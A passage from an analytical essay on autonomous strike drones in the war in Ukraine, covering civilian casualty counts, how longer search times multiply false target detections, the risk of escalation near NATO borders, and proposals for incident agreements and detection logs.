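The UN's figures for territory that Ukraine is attacking are much less complete. About 11 percent of the earlier casualties, 61 killed and 282 injured, were not among those the UN attributed to Russian attacks in Ukrainian-controlled territory. In October 2026 the monitors verified 12 civilian deaths in occupied territory, while Russian authorities claimed at least 90. The monitors have no access to the territory, so they could not check most of those claims. Russian officials may exaggerate, but the UN's lower count is too incomplete to show that Ukraine's Hornets and Crimean test flights are sparing civilians.

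### How a small error could become a large one

An unintended engagement becomes more likely the longer a drone spends searching for targets. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its launch crew already suspects is there. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours and attack any radar it finds. Even if both used the same faulty recognition software, the Harpy would have many more chances to find a wrong target.

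The same effect can be large for drones. Suppose the software searches a strip 350 m wide with five civilian vehicles per square kilometre and wrongly flags 1 percent of them. An FPV drone that searches only the last 300 m covers about 0.1 square kilometres and makes a false detection roughly once in 190 flights. A drone that searches for an hour at 100 km/h covers 35 square kilometres and makes 1.75 false detections on average. It would usually have to find a real target within about half an hour to avoid attacking a civilian vehicle first. Both drones run the same software, so a laboratory test would give identical results for them.

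Ukrainian specialists recognise the risk of an unintended engagement. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a system error during a 200 km autonomous flight could turn the drone into a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He thought an operator should first guide the drone to the target's area, and expected operators to remain necessary for some time. Irina Terekh, chief executive of Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range weapons, also said that a person should make the final decision. Fire Point's weapons mostly need to find a known place on a map, so the company loses less by waiting for a person to decide than a unit hunting trucks would.

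An error can also do more harm when the target burns, explodes or supplies a city. A small warhead does far more damage if it hits a propane tank, a chemical store or power station equipment than if it hits a wall. Russian developers reportedly trained the Molniya to look for propane tanks, so misidentifying the building next to a tank could matter more than misidentifying the tank.

An error near a NATO border could do the most harm. Romania, a NATO member, lies across the Danube from Ukrainian river ports that Russia has attacked with long-range drones. A crosswind that pushes a drone 3 km off course, as in the earlier navigation example, could carry it over the river. A drone that only flies to coordinates would then hit a field or a house, but one that searches for fuel tanks or ships might find some on the Romanian side and attack them accurately, which would look much more deliberate.

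Whether such an accident led to a wider crisis would depend on how governments interpreted it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. A NATO government would probably reason similarly about one stray drone, because a single drone makes little sense as an attack on the alliance.

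Shared software could remove that clue. If 30 drones with the same fault crossed the river on one night and dived at fuel tanks, their number and accuracy would suggest an order rather than an accident. Russia might be unable to prove it was an accident, since drones without a link send back no recordings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unanticipated escalation and poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings among the new risks of AI-guided weapons, and an accident of this kind would involve both.

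Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the one American and Soviet navies used during the Cold War to manage dangerous encounters at sea. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about systems that use machine learning. Russia and NATO could use such an agreement, although a Russian explanation would not be very convincing without evidence. Britain accepted that the Patriot had shot down its Tornado by mistake, since an ally had launched the missile and investigators could examine what went wrong. If a drone kept a readable record of its last detections, a hostile government would have at least some evidence to check.
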